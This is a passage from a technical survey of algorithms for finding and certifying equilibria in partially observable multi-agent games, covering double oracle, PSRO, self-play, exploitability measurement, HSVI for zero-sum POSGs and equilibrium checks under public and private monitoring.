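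The original algorithm needs a game of fixed length. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) extended it to endless games by giving each agent a finite-state controller. The partners' controllers then become part of the hidden state, as in the grim-trigger calculation. You, Schutz and colleagues adapted this framework to large team problems with deterministic actions and observations, such as robot navigation.

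When players have different payoffs, one player's gain can be another's loss, so alternating best replies are no longer guaranteed to stop. Potential games keep this guarantee because a single function increases whenever any player improves their own payoff. In any game, if alternating exact best replies stop, they stop at a Nash equilibrium.

### Growing a pool of strategies

An algorithm can also prevent cycling by using fictitious play, in which each new strategy is a best reply to the average of all the opponent's earlier ones. In matching pennies, the latest reply keeps switching between heads and tails, but the averages approach equal probabilities. Rudolph and colleagues describe how a player can play such an average by drawing one of the past strategies at the start of the game and following it to the end.

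Double oracle keeps a pool of strategies for each player and solves the smaller game in which players may choose only from their pools. It then computes each player's best reply, among all strategies, to the other's equilibrium mixture and adds it to that player's pool. Suppose each pool in matching pennies starts with only heads. Player 2's best reply is tails, so player 2 adds it. Player 2 then plays tails in the smaller game, so player 1 adds tails too. Both players now mix heads and tails equally in equilibrium, and the search stops because no strategy outside the pools does better. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of both methods' output falls to zero with more iterations, provided the best replies are exact.

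A search that uses pools can still end at a poor equilibrium. If both pools in the noisy prisoner's dilemma start with "always cooperate", the first reply to join them is "always defect". In the small game, defection is better whatever the other player does, so both players choose it. The best reply to "always defect" is "always defect" itself, which is already in the pool, so the search stops at a payoff of 0. Grim trigger never enters the pool because it is not needed as a reply to any strategy the search has considered.

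Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply double oracle to games too large for exact calculation. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best reply, and simulated games estimate the payoffs for each pair of strategies in the pool. Both steps take a lot of computation, because each iteration requires solving a learning problem and a pool of 50 strategies per player has 2,500 pairings. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aim to reduce this computation. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate policies that people can read. Approximation also weakens double oracle's guarantee, since the search will stop too early if the learner misses a profitable reply.

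These methods have not done well in comparisons with others. In 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that PSRO and a neural version of fictitious play did not outperform simpler methods in which both players improve at once. *BluffJAX* (2026) tested neural fictitious self-play at two-player Texas hold'em against ReBeL, a system that combines learning with search. The fictitious-play agents typically lost money, even though they trained on twice as many samples as the ReBeL agent.

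### Deleting plans instead of choosing opponents

Alternating replies and strategy pools both begin with a few strategies, so the result depends on which ones they start with. The dynamic programming algorithm of Bernstein and colleagues avoids this by considering every plan and deleting those a player doesn't need. It works backwards from the last period, lengthening the surviving plans with the same kind of backup as value iteration.

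A player's belief in this algorithm covers the state of the world and the plans that the other players will follow. The algorithm deletes plan j if some mixture of the player's other plans does at least as well in every case:

Σₖ p(k) vₖ(s, q) ≥ vⱼ(s, q) for every state s and every surviving plan q of the others.

Here vₖ(s, q) is the payoff from plan k, and p(k) is its weight in the mixture. A linear program finds suitable weights if any exist. Deleting one player's plans leaves the others with fewer cases to consider, which may allow further deletions, so the algorithm cycles through the players until it can delete no more plans.

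On the radio problem with two gigabytes of memory, listing all plans was possible for three periods, and the algorithm reached four. It kept about 1 per cent of the 32,768 plans per node that a full list would have contained. If both nodes' stores start full, the best pair of four-period plans earns 3.89, close to the limit of one message per period. The saving does not last long, because with about 330 plans each, the next step would generate roughly 218,000 candidates per node (2 × 330²), and the value of each depends on which candidate the other node follows.

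In a team problem, the algorithm finishes by picking the highest-scoring combination of surviving plans, which is optimal. In other games it outputs a set of plans for each player, and choosing among them is a separate problem. An equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original, because every deleted plan has a surviving substitute that does at least as well. However, the algorithm also deletes plans that only tie with another. If player 1 is indifferent between two plans but player 2 does far better under one of them, the algorithm may delete that one and every equilibrium that uses it.

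The algorithm narrows the choice of strategies more in some games than in others. In matching pennies, heads and tails are each a best reply to some belief, so the algorithm deletes nothing. In a noisy prisoner's dilemma of known length, it deletes nearly everything. It first rules out cooperation in the last period. The opponent will then defect in the last period whatever happened before, so cooperating in the period before has no benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Only constant defection survives. The cooperative equilibria of the infinitely repeated game depend on there being no last period, and the algorithm covers only games of finite length. Iwasaki and colleagues give two reasons for their own approach: this limit, and the fact that the algorithm is not guaranteed to identify an equilibrium.

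### Learning by self-play

In self-play, all players learn at the same time, and often one network plays every side. Because no player's strategy stays fixed, the guarantees for single-agent learning do not apply. Rudolph and colleagues note that simple self-play can produce strategies that are as exploitable as possible. They also note that policy-gradient learners, which adjust action probabilities a little at a time, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically instead of reaching an equilibrium.

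A penalty can stop the cycling. In the method known as magnetic mirror descent, each player's next policy at a decision point maximises

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ),

where q(A) is the estimated value of action A, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, typically one that chooses at random. The third keeps it close to the current policy πₜ, so that neither player lurches to a full best reply. The pull towards ρ has a price, because with α fixed the players settle near an equilibrium instead of at one. A rival method, regularised Nash dynamics, repeatedly resets the reference policy to the current one and so can approach an equilibrium exactly.

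Rudolph and colleagues argued that ordinary policy-gradient methods already contain similar terms, and that earlier studies had tuned those methods badly. Their experiments on five two-player zero-sum games supported this. The best method still depends on the game. In 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, *NashDreamer* estimated that an exploiter could gain 0.73 in total against magnetic mirror descent and 0.36 against regularised Nash dynamics. In a small version of Battleship, the estimates were 1.02 and 1.16, which reverses the order, but the uncertainty was larger than the difference.

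Self-play has also produced some of the strongest players of large games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with plain policy-gradient self-play, rewarding it only for wins. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports the first superhuman player of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. That player combined self-play with search during the game.

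These results come from games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. When interests partly overlap, reaching an equilibrium is easier than reaching a good one. Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Phi-Actor-Critic* that independent learners often settle on equilibria with low total payoffs. Their method seeks correlated equilibria, where players may coordinate their random choices and no player gains by replacing one of its actions with another. It maximises the players' total payoff while penalising the estimated gain from such replacements. The theory covers exactly calculated gains in a repeated game, but the algorithm estimates them with a neural network, so its output comes without a certificate.

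### What the learner sees, and when

Best-reply methods do not generally require perfect observation. A player who knows the opponent's rule can compute a best reply without seeing the opponent's actions, as in the grim-trigger calculation. A learning algorithm does not need to know the rule, because it can estimate the value of its actions from its own signals and payoffs. Rudolph and colleagues' games included phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, in both of which a player cannot see where the opponent has moved.

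Some methods do use more information while they search than the players will have during play:

| Method | Information used to find strategies | Information used in play |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming (Bernstein and colleagues) | The full rules of the game | Own signals |
| JESP (Nair and colleagues) | The full rules and the partners' plans | Own signals |
| *NashDreamer* | Both players' actions and signals | Own actions and signals |
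| Phi-Actor-Critic (Lee and colleagues) | The true state and all actions | Own signals and a running regret score |
| Independent learning | Own actions, signals and payoffs | Own actions and signals |
| Short-memory replies (Zhu and Lin) | The opponents' rules | The state and everyone's recent actions |

Only the last of these requires observing opponents' actions during play. The approach in the third and fourth rows is called centralised training with decentralised execution. It typically uses a critic network, which has access to everything and estimates how well play is going, and an actor network, which chooses actions from one player's own record. The critic is not needed after training, so the players can follow the resulting strategies using only their own records.

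A best-reply calculation can overstate the gain from deviating if the deviating player chooses actions using information it would not have in the game. Suppose an adversary could see the current state of a grim-trigger opponent in the independent-error game. It would cooperate until the opponent began to punish and then defect, earning W = 1 + 0.9 × (5/6) × W, or 4. The best reply that relies on private signals earns only 3.12, and grim trigger itself earns 3.06. A test with the informed adversary would put the gain from deviating at 0.94, when the true gain is 0.059. In the correlated-error game, the informed adversary earns 5.52 against 5.31 for grim trigger, although grim trigger is an equilibrium there and the true gain is zero. The informed adversary's gain is still an upper bound on the true gain, since a player who sees less cannot gain more.

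### Measuring exploitability

For n players, exploitability is the average gain from switching to a best reply:

e(σ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over σᵢ′ of Vᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(σ) ].

Some papers report the sum of the gains, called NashConv, which for two players is twice the exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game the terms Vᵢ(σ) cancel, so NashConv is the sum of the two best replies' payoffs. Grim trigger with independent errors has an exploitability of 0.059 and a NashConv of 0.118.

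Results against particular opponents do not measure how exploitable an agent is. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed test opponents can reward an agent for exploiting their quirks while it remains vulnerable itself. Strength is also not always transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. In 13-card Goofspiel, *NashDreamer* found no difference in head-to-head win rates between its agents and those trained without a learned model of the game, but an opponent trained to exploit each agent gained about half as much against the *NashDreamer* agents as against the others. The Generals.io agent's 189–67 score shows that it is stronger than one excellent human, but a specially trained opponent might do better against it.

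Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in small games. Choosing legal actions at random has an exploitability of 0.458 in Kuhn poker, which has three cards, and 2.374 in Leduc poker, which has six. Rudolph and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly in games with millions of decision points, in under two minutes each. For larger games, researchers usually train an adversary to approximate it, as they did for Solly, an AI that plays Liar's Poker. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) designed a general method of this kind in *Approximate Exploitability*. It combines deep learning with search, whereas earlier approximations had relied on poker-specific knowledge.

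Trained adversaries have found large weaknesses in some agents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, adversaries beat independently trained agents 96 per cent of the time on one side of the screen and 91 per cent on the other. Agents trained against a league of varied opponents did little better, losing 94 per cent of the time on either side. The adversary trained against Solly gained much less, about 0.25 units per round against Solly's later versions, according to *Beyond Reasoning*.

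To measure exploitability, an adversary must maximize its own payoff, but many robustness tests train it to reduce the other player's payoff. These objectives coincide in zero-sum games but can differ in other games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a cooperative example in which one of the adversary's actions makes both players lose 1 whatever the other player does. An adversary trained to do harm always picks that action. The other player can't learn anything that would help, and no self-interested partner would behave that way. The paper therefore requires the adversary's strategy to be a best reply to some possible partner. This makes the adversary a fairer test of whether an agent can adapt to partners, but the test no longer measures distance from equilibrium.

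### Gains that a trained adversary misses

A trained adversary's gain is only a lower bound on what a best reply could gain. A large gain therefore rules out an equilibrium, but the adversary may gain nothing even when a profitable reply exists. To certify an approximate equilibrium, an analyst needs an upper bound on the best reply's gain, which is easiest to obtain in two-player zero-sum games.

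Training several adversaries tightens the lower bound. *NashDreamer* trains ten per position for 3,000 steps each, then tests each over 100,000 games. Figures from such tests are comparable only between methods tested with the same amount of adversary training. Even then the ranking can mislead, because one strategy's weaknesses may be harder to find than another's. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains adversaries with three different learning algorithms. On its hardest test, the two weaker algorithms achieved at least 94 per cent of the strongest one's gain, and further training changed the results by less than 1 per cent. This is good evidence that training has levelled off, but learners that explore in similar ways can all miss the same deviation.

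Sampling noise is a separate source of error, and it can hide a gain as small as the 1/17 over grim trigger. Suppose the total payoff in a single run has a standard deviation of 2. Estimating each strategy's average payoff with a standard error of half the gain, 1/34, takes (2 × 34)² = 4,624 runs per strategy. That is not enough to be confident of a difference, because the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √2 times larger, which makes the gain only 1.4 standard errors. Making the gain two standard errors takes about 9,200 runs per strategy, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level takes about 18,000.

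A simulator can reduce the number of runs needed by using the same random draws for both strategies. The best reply differs from grim trigger only when the player's first signal is bad, which happens in one run out of six. In the other five, the two strategies earn the same, so these runs add no noise to the estimated gain. If the remaining runs are as noisy as before, about 1,600 pairs of runs are enough for the gain to reach two standard errors. The same runs also show that grim trigger is weak after a bad first signal, where the best reply gains 0.35 on average, six times the overall figure.

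All of this assumes that someone has already proposed the right deviation. With 100,000 runs, the standard error would be about 0.006, and anyone who tested the three-state strategy would clearly see the gain. A search limited to two-state automata would still miss it.

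## Zero-sum games, where a solution can be certified

Even if a trained adversary gains nothing against a strategy, a better one might. In a two-player zero-sum game, an analyst can determine whether any adversary could gain, because the two players' best replies bound the value of the game from above and below.

Let V(σ₁, σ₂) be player 1's expected payoff, which player 2 wants to make as small as possible. Strategy σ₁ guarantees player 1 at least

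L(σ₁) = min over σ₂ of V(σ₁, σ₂),

its payoff against player 2's best reply. Similarly, σ₂ holds player 1 to at most

U(σ₂) = max over σ₁ of V(σ₁, σ₂).

L can never exceed U. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the highest L equals the lowest U in any finite game where the players may randomise. That number is the value of the game, and it is the expected payoff in every equilibrium.

The difference U(σ₂) − L(σ₁) is the duality gap, which equals NashConv, or twice the exploitability. Since V(σ₁, σ₂) lies between L(σ₁) and U(σ₂), a gap of ε means that neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Checking this bound does not require knowing the game's value or any equilibrium.

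Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, test their algorithm on a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 2 when both coins show heads, wins 1 when both show tails, and loses 1 otherwise. If player 1 shows heads with probability x, it earns 3x − 1 against heads and 1 − 2x against tails. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same two formulas give what it earns with heads and with tails when player 2 shows heads with probability x. If both players use the same probability of heads, the bounds are:

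| Probability of heads | Player 1's guarantee L | Player 2's cap U | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first row proves that the value lies between 0 and 0.5. The last row proves that it is 0.2 and that the strategies are an equilibrium.

In a large game, exact best replies may take too long to compute, but any upper bound on U and any lower bound on L still give a valid certificate. An adversary trained against σ₂ gives a lower bound on U, which is the wrong direction for a certificate.

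### Planning without seeing the signals

One way to solve a zero-sum POSG of finite length is to write it out as a game tree. A linear program over each player's sequences of moves then gives an exact equilibrium. Alternatively, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) repeatedly traverses the tree and, at each private history, shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more. Both approaches need the whole tree, which grows exponentially with the number of periods. Delage and colleagues compare their method with CFR+, a fast variant of CFR.

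Dynamic programming would split the game into smaller problems, one per period, but these problems are hard to define. A player's private history is not enough to define one, because the player's expected payoff also depends on what the opponent has seen and how the opponent will respond.

The solution is to plan for both players at once, from outside the game. Imagine a planner who gives each player a decision rule in each period, meaning a table of action probabilities for every private history the player might have. The planner never learns which histories occurred. It knows the rules it has issued, though, and can therefore calculate the occupancy state: the joint probability o(s, h₁, h₂) of hidden state s and private histories h₁ and h₂, given the strategies so far. If the players follow rules d₁ and d₂, the next occupancy state is

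o′(s′, h₁a₁z₁, h₂a₂z₂) = Σₛ o(s, h₁, h₂) d₁(a₁ | h₁) d₂(a₂ | h₂) Pr(s′, z₁, z₂ | s, a₁, a₂),

where h₁a₁z₁ is the history h₁ extended by player 1's new action and signal. Nothing in this step is random from the planner's point of view. The players face a game with hidden information, while the planner faces one with a fully known, if very large, state. Its value satisfies a Bellman equation:

v(o) = max over d₁ of min over d₂ of { r(o, d₁, d₂) + δ v(o′) },

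where r(o, d₁, d₂) is player 1's expected payoff in the current period.

Researchers first used occupancy states for teams, whose members agree on their rules in advance. Opponents want to deceive each other and don't know each other's rules, so neither can calculate the occupancy state. Delage and colleagues proved that the Bellman equation still gives the correct value.

A planner can compute the correct value of a game and still return a strategy that the opponent can exploit. Delage and colleagues write matching pennies as a two-period game in which player 1 sets its coin first and player 2 sets its own without seeing it. After the first period, the occupancy state is just x, the probability that player 1's coin shows heads. Player 2 then picks the better of its two replies, so the remaining game is worth min(3x − 1, 1 − 2x) to player 1. Player 1 maximizes this by choosing x = 0.4, which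 gives the correct value, 0.2. But at x = 0.4 player 2 is indifferent between its replies, and the planner may well return the strategy of showing heads every time. Player 1 could then show heads every time too and earn 2, because player 2's reply was computed for x = 0.4 and player 2 cannot see that x has changed.

### Narrowing the bounds

Delage and colleagues adapted heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), an established method for POMDPs, to zero-sum POSGs. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every occupancy state and improves them where they matter for the starting position. It computes each bound from strategies it has stored. The most player 1 could earn against one of player 2's stored plans is an upper bound on the value, because player 2 could always use that plan.

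A simplified run on matching pennies shows how this also repairs the strategies. Suppose player 2's only stored plan is to show heads half the time. Player 1 earns 0.5x against it. This upper bound is highest at x = 1, so the search tries that point next and finds that player 2's best reply to constant heads is tails, against which player 1 earns 1 − 2x. With both plans stored, the upper bound is the smaller of 0.5x and 1 − 2x, which peaks at 0.2 when x = 0.4. The linear program that finds this peak also returns weights for player 2's plans, 0.8 on the even mix and 0.2 on tails, so player 2 shows heads with probability 0.4. Player 1 then earns 0.2 whatever x it chooses, so it no longer gains from the earlier deviation. The same steps from player 1's side raise the lower bound from 0 to 0.2, and the bounds meet.

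In a longer game, each iteration has a forward and a backward pass. In the forward pass, which begins at the start of the game, player 1 takes the decision rule that looks best under the upper bound, and player 2 takes the one that looks best under the lower bound. Their choices determine the next occupancy state. The pass stops at the last period, or earlier if the two bounds are close enough at the current state. The backward pass solves linear programs at each visited state and stores the resulting plans with their bounds. The algorithm finishes when the gap between the bounds at the start is at most ε, and the stored plans then form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

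The algorithm also needs bounds at occupancy states it has never visited. Delage and colleagues proved that the value cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the distance between two states. Without discounting, the multiple is half the range of payoffs times the number of periods left. A bound at one state therefore holds at another if it is loosened by this multiple times the distance between them. This guarantees that the search ends in finite time for any ε above zero, including in infinite-horizon games with discounting. The guarantee is weak in practice, because the number of iterations may depend on how many small regions are needed to cover the space of occupancy states.

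Delage and colleagues compared the linear program on the game tree, CFR+ and HSVI on five small games, with a one-hour limit and a target gap of 1 per cent of the largest possible. The linear program was usually much faster. In a three-period competitive game with a tiger behind one of two doors, it took 48 seconds and CFR+ took 30 minutes, while HSVI had a gap of 3.8 per cent after the hour. HSVI was more useful when the tree was too large for the other two methods. With five periods of a game between two recycling robots, neither the linear program nor CFR+ returned a result, and HSVI reached a gap of 10.7 per cent. With five periods of the tiger game, HSVI's gap was 53 per cent, which is valid but too wide to be useful.

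### Sampling occupancy states

*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) changed both the state and the bounds. Each player plans with its own state, the occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state that the player's rules allow, whatever the opponent has done. In matching pennies, player 2's occupancy set after the first period contains every x from 0 to 1. Player 2 plans for the worst of these by choosing its probability of heads, y, to minimise the larger of 3y − 1 and 1 − 2y. This gives y = 0.4, so the strategy is safe without repair.

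Occupancy sets are too unwieldy to compute with directly. Escudie and colleagues showed that their values follow from the values of single occupancy states, which have a convenient form. Leaving out public signals, it is

v(o) = max over π₁ of Σ Pr(h₂) × min over π₂ of V(π₁, π₂ | h₂),

where the sum runs over player 2's private histories and π₁ and π₂ are plans for the remaining periods. Player 2 knows its own history, so it can choose a separate reply for each one. Plans computed at one occupancy state therefore give usable values at any other, with no loosening for distance.

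The form also shrinks the linear programs. With two actions and two signals, player 2 has 64 possible private histories after three periods and 2⁶⁴ deterministic decision rules. The program that HSVI would ideally solve has a constraint for each rule, so Delage and colleagues restrict it to rules already encountered in the search. In the newer program, the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of histories, which still quadruples every period.

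Their algorithm, point-based value iteration, performs backups at a finite sample of occupancy states and adds new ones far from those it already has. Escudie and colleagues bound the exploitability of the resulting strategies in terms of δ, the largest distance from any reachable conditional distribution (over the state and the opponent's history, given one's own) to the nearest sampled one. With payoffs of at most m in size, n periods and no discounting, the bound is 2mδn(n + 1). For ten periods and payoffs up to 1, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.1 would need δ below 0.0005, on a scale where distances can reach 2. The bound shows that denser samples bring the strategies closer to equilibrium, but a practical certificate requires calculating best replies to the finished strategies.

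Escudie and colleagues ran three versions, one without pruning and two with it, on eight games for two hours each. At horizon seven, the best version reached an exploitability of 0.00 in an adversarial tiger game with value −1.40 and in a competitive form of the two-node radio problem with value 0.14. It reached 0.02 in the recycling game, which has a value of about 0.5. At this horizon, HSVI timed out on every game, and CFR+ ran out of memory on every game except matching pennies.

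Performance was much worse in pursuit games on small grids, where payoffs go down to −100. With a horizon of four, exploitability on one 3 × 3 grid was 95 without pruning and 6 with the most effective pruning. The runs at horizon ten produced values but no exploitability figures, because the best replies took too long to compute. The versions also disagreed at that horizon, giving uncertified estimates of 0.17, 0.18 and 0.20 for the value of the radio game.

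### Improving one pair of strategies

Point-based value iteration tries to know the value over a wide area, and the sample it needs grows quickly with the horizon. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, keep a single strategy for each player instead. In each iteration, the algorithm:

1. follows the two current strategies forward, with a little random exploration, to get one occupancy state per period;
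2. works backward through those states and uses a linear program to find, for each player, the decision rule with the best guaranteed payoff if the player keeps its current strategy afterwards;
3. moves each current rule a small step towards the new one.

The small step makes the algorithm "conservative" and guards against cycling, as averaging does in fictitious play. The linear programs are smaller because each refers to one continuation strategy instead of a growing collection. The algorithm also calculates what each player's strategy guarantees as it runs, so estimating the duality gap takes little extra computation.

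Escudie and colleagues proved that the strategies converge to the set of equilibria if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the local calculations are exact and exploration covers enough of the game. Unlike the proof for HSVI, theirs does not bound how long the method takes to reach a chosen accuracy. They tested the method on four games with horizons from 2 to 100. Each entry below gives exploitability, then running time in brackets. The paper does not state the unit of time, so only the ratios between running times are informative.

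| Game and horizon | Value found | Conservative policy iteration | Point-based value iteration | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 10 | 0.18 | 0.01 (100) | 0.01 (637) | 0.02 (380) |
| Radio, 100 | 1.06 | 0.03 (1,920) | timed out | 0.2 (10,042) |
| Matching pennies, 50 | 10 | 0 (217) | timed out | 0.03 (718) |
| Recycling, 10 | 0.63 | 0.07 (505) | 0.06 (3,232) | 0.15 (1,249) |
| Recycling, 100 | 4.9 | 0.68 (4,180) | timed out | 2 (13,087) |
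| Adversarial tiger, 10 | −1.97 | 0.24 (824) | 0.18 (956) | 0.3 (3,901) |

The new method performs clearly better at long horizons, though an exploitability of 0.68 in a game worth 4.9 is a rough solution. Point-based value iteration found better strategies in the tiger game. Some of CFR+'s time went to measuring exploitability. Excluding that, its time in the tiger game was 556, compared with 824 for conservative policy iteration.

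Pruning accounts for much of the method's ability to solve longer games. Two private histories that imply the same beliefs about everything else can share one entry in the decision rule, and some games have many such histories. Without pruning, solving five periods of the radio game took 2,176 units of time instead of 29.

The exploitability figures are approximate and depend on the set-up. For the adversarial tiger game at horizon seven, the 2025 paper reports an exploitability of 0.00 for the best version of point-based value iteration, while the 2026 paper reports 0.1 for its own run of the method. Horizon labels also differ. Matching pennies at horizon four is worth 0.6 in the 2025 tests and 0.8 in the 2026 tests, because the 2026 version counts one more round of play.

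### One-sided information and public observations

The occupancy state is large because each player must reason about the other's private history. Most of this reasoning is unnecessary if one player knows everything, including what the other has seen. The only remaining uncertainty is then the other player's uncertainty about the hidden state, so the value is a function of that player's belief, as in a POMDP.

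In the pursuit game of *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016), the evader always knows where the pursuers are, while the pursuers have only a belief about the evader. The value depends on the pursuers' positions and that belief, not on past moves, and it is convex and piecewise linear, so value iteration works for infinite-horizon discounted games. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017) extended HSVI to games with this one-sided information in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, proved that it converges, and tested it on pursuit, patrolling and search games. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020) treated the same class at greater length in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, again without a fixed horizon. Tomásek and colleagues (2021) dropped discounting in *Solving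 Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games*. Their algorithm solves versions of the game cut off at increasing depths, and they derived the depth needed for any chosen precision.

A one-sided model still gives a security planner a valid guarantee when the real attacker knows less than the model assumes, but the guarantee can be far too pessimistic. In matching pennies, an opponent who could see player 1's coin would win every round, so the one-sided model guarantees player 1 only −1, although the true value of the game is 0.2.

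*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations* (Horák and Bosanský, 2019) studies games where each player lacks some information about the state but can reconstruct the other's beliefs. This simplifies the game because a pair of beliefs can replace the distribution over private histories. The value is convex in the maximising player's belief and concave in the minimising player's, which again allows upper and lower bounds. The algorithm closely approximated the value of games with hundreds of states. The common-information method applies a related idea to games that are not zero-sum.

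### Why general payoffs break the method

The bounds work because player 2 gains exactly what player 1 loses. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum, player 1 can guarantee itself 0 by always defecting, and player 2 can hold it to 0 by always defecting too, so the bounds meet at 0. But with strongly correlated errors (p = 0.9, q = 0.01 and s = 0.08), grim trigger is an equilibrium that gives each player 5.31. Player 2 could hold player 1 to 0, but it would lose its own 5.31 by doing so.

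Outside zero-sum games, players also can't always combine strategies from different equilibria. In a zero-sum game, if (a, b) and (a′, b′) are equilibria, then so is (a, b′), because a guarantees player 1 the value of the game and b′ stops player 1 from getting more. Two players can therefore compute their strategies separately and still be in equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who plays grim trigger from one equilibrium may meet an opponent who plays constant defection from another. The first player then earns −1.09 and the second 2.18. This pair is not an equilibrium, because the first player would do better to defect.

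Dynamic programming fails for a related reason. The Bellman equation replaces the rest of the game with one number for each occupancy state, but in the prisoner's dilemma the rest of the game may be worth 5.31 to each player, or 0, depending on which equilibrium follows. Choosing one of these values does not solve the problem. Suppose the planner assigns 5.31 to every occupancy state because the players could always start grim trigger afresh. Defecting now then appears to be worth 2 + 0.9 × 5.31 = 6.78, against 5.78 for cooperating, so the planner recommends defection. But against an opponent using grim trigger, defecting for good earns only 2.18, because that opponent will probably see a bad signal and stop cooperating. The planner's calculation is wrong because it assumes the opponent will forget its own signal and agree to start afresh. To evaluate a deviation correctly, a method for general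 payoffs must hold the opponent's whole strategy fixed and work out what the opponent has probably seen.

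## Why private monitoring makes an equilibrium hard to check

When all players see the same signals, no one has to infer what an opponent has seen, and a verifier can test an automaton strategy with a short list of comparisons. With private signals, the list becomes infinite, and the recursive reasoning that economists use to find equilibria no longer works.

### Shared signals and public equilibria

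Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, and each sees every action without error. Both use grim trigger in the form where any defection, including a player's own, starts the punishment. After every history, both automata are in R or both are in P, and both players know which. In R, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 2, because the other player then punishes forever. In P, defecting is worth 0 and cooperating is worth −1. By the one-shot deviation principle, these two comparisons prove that grim trigger is an equilibrium, although the game has infinitely many histories. In general, the verifier makes one comparison per player for each joint state and each alternative action, so a game with two players, three actions each and five joint states needs 20 comparisons.

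Checking an equilibrium is nearly as easy under public monitoring. Suppose both players see the same letter after each round, and it is g with probability 0.9 if both cooperated, 0.3 if one defected and 0.2 if both did. If both base their play on these letters alone, their automata are always in the same state. Under grim trigger, state R is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26, while defecting in R is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 5.26 = 3.42. State P works as before, so two comparisons are again enough. In Mailath and Morris's general test, each shared state defines a one-shot game whose payoffs are the current payoff plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The strategies are an equilibrium exactly when the prescribed actions are a Nash equilibrium of every one of these games.

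In what economists call a perfect public equilibrium, the players' strategies depend only on the public signals and form a Nash equilibrium after every sequence of those signals. A player cannot gain by also using its private record of its own past actions, because an opponent who responds only to the public signals will behave the same way whatever that record contains.

Since the rest of the game is always another equilibrium of the same game, the set of equilibrium payoffs has a recursive structure. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti described it in 1990. Let W be a set of payoff pairs that the players might receive from tomorrow on. A pair v is achievable today if there are actions a, and a promised pair γ(y) in W for each public signal y, such that

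vᵢ = (1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δ Σ ρ(y | a) γᵢ(y)

for each player i, and neither player would do better with another action. Here uᵢ is today's payoff and ρ(y | a) is the probability of signal y. The method starts with every feasible pair that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself, keeps the achievable pairs and their averages, and repeats. The sets shrink towards the set of equilibrium payoffs.

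*An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) turns this into a program for games with up to three actions per player and four signals. The program covers pure strategies and lets the players coordinate on a public random draw each period. The test case is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. The good signal has probability 2/3 if neither player defects, 1/2 if one does and 1/4 if both do. At discount factors of 0.8 or less, only constant defection survives. At 0.9 the program stopped after 44 rounds.

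The number of corner points of the set grows exponentially, and an exact run took about 64 hours for 17 rounds. Smoothing the boundary cut the computing time to about ten minutes. Without smoothing, a run that stops early still gives an upper bound on the equilibrium payoffs. Smoothing drops corner points, which makes a convex set smaller, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

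Grim trigger is not an equilibrium in Karabegovic's game, however patient the players are. For these payoffs, Mailath and Morris derive the condition δ > 1/(3 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/2), which requires a discount factor above 1. Any cooperation at a discount factor of 0.9 must therefore use other strategies, and the recursion can find their payoffs without anyone guessing the strategies first.

### What private signals take away

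With private signals, two histories can leave a player's own automaton in the same state but give the player different beliefs about the state of the other player's automaton, so a verifier can't automatically treat those histories alike. Under perfect monitoring, everyone knows the joint state of the automata after each history, and the verifier can treat all histories that lead to the same joint state alike. The number of histories alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because it is the same in both cases. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, each period adds one of four combinations of action and signal to a player's private history, and under perfect monitoring it adds one of four action pairs. Either way, there are 4ᵗ possible histories after t periods, or 1,048,576 after ten.

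For example, let both players use grim trigger with independent errors, so that each signal is wrong with probability 1/6, and let both be certain at the start that the other is in R. Consider a player who sees only good signals until its first bad one:

| Round of first bad signal | Belief that the other is in R, before the round | The same belief after the bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.833 |
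| 2 | 0.833 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.801 | 0.372 |
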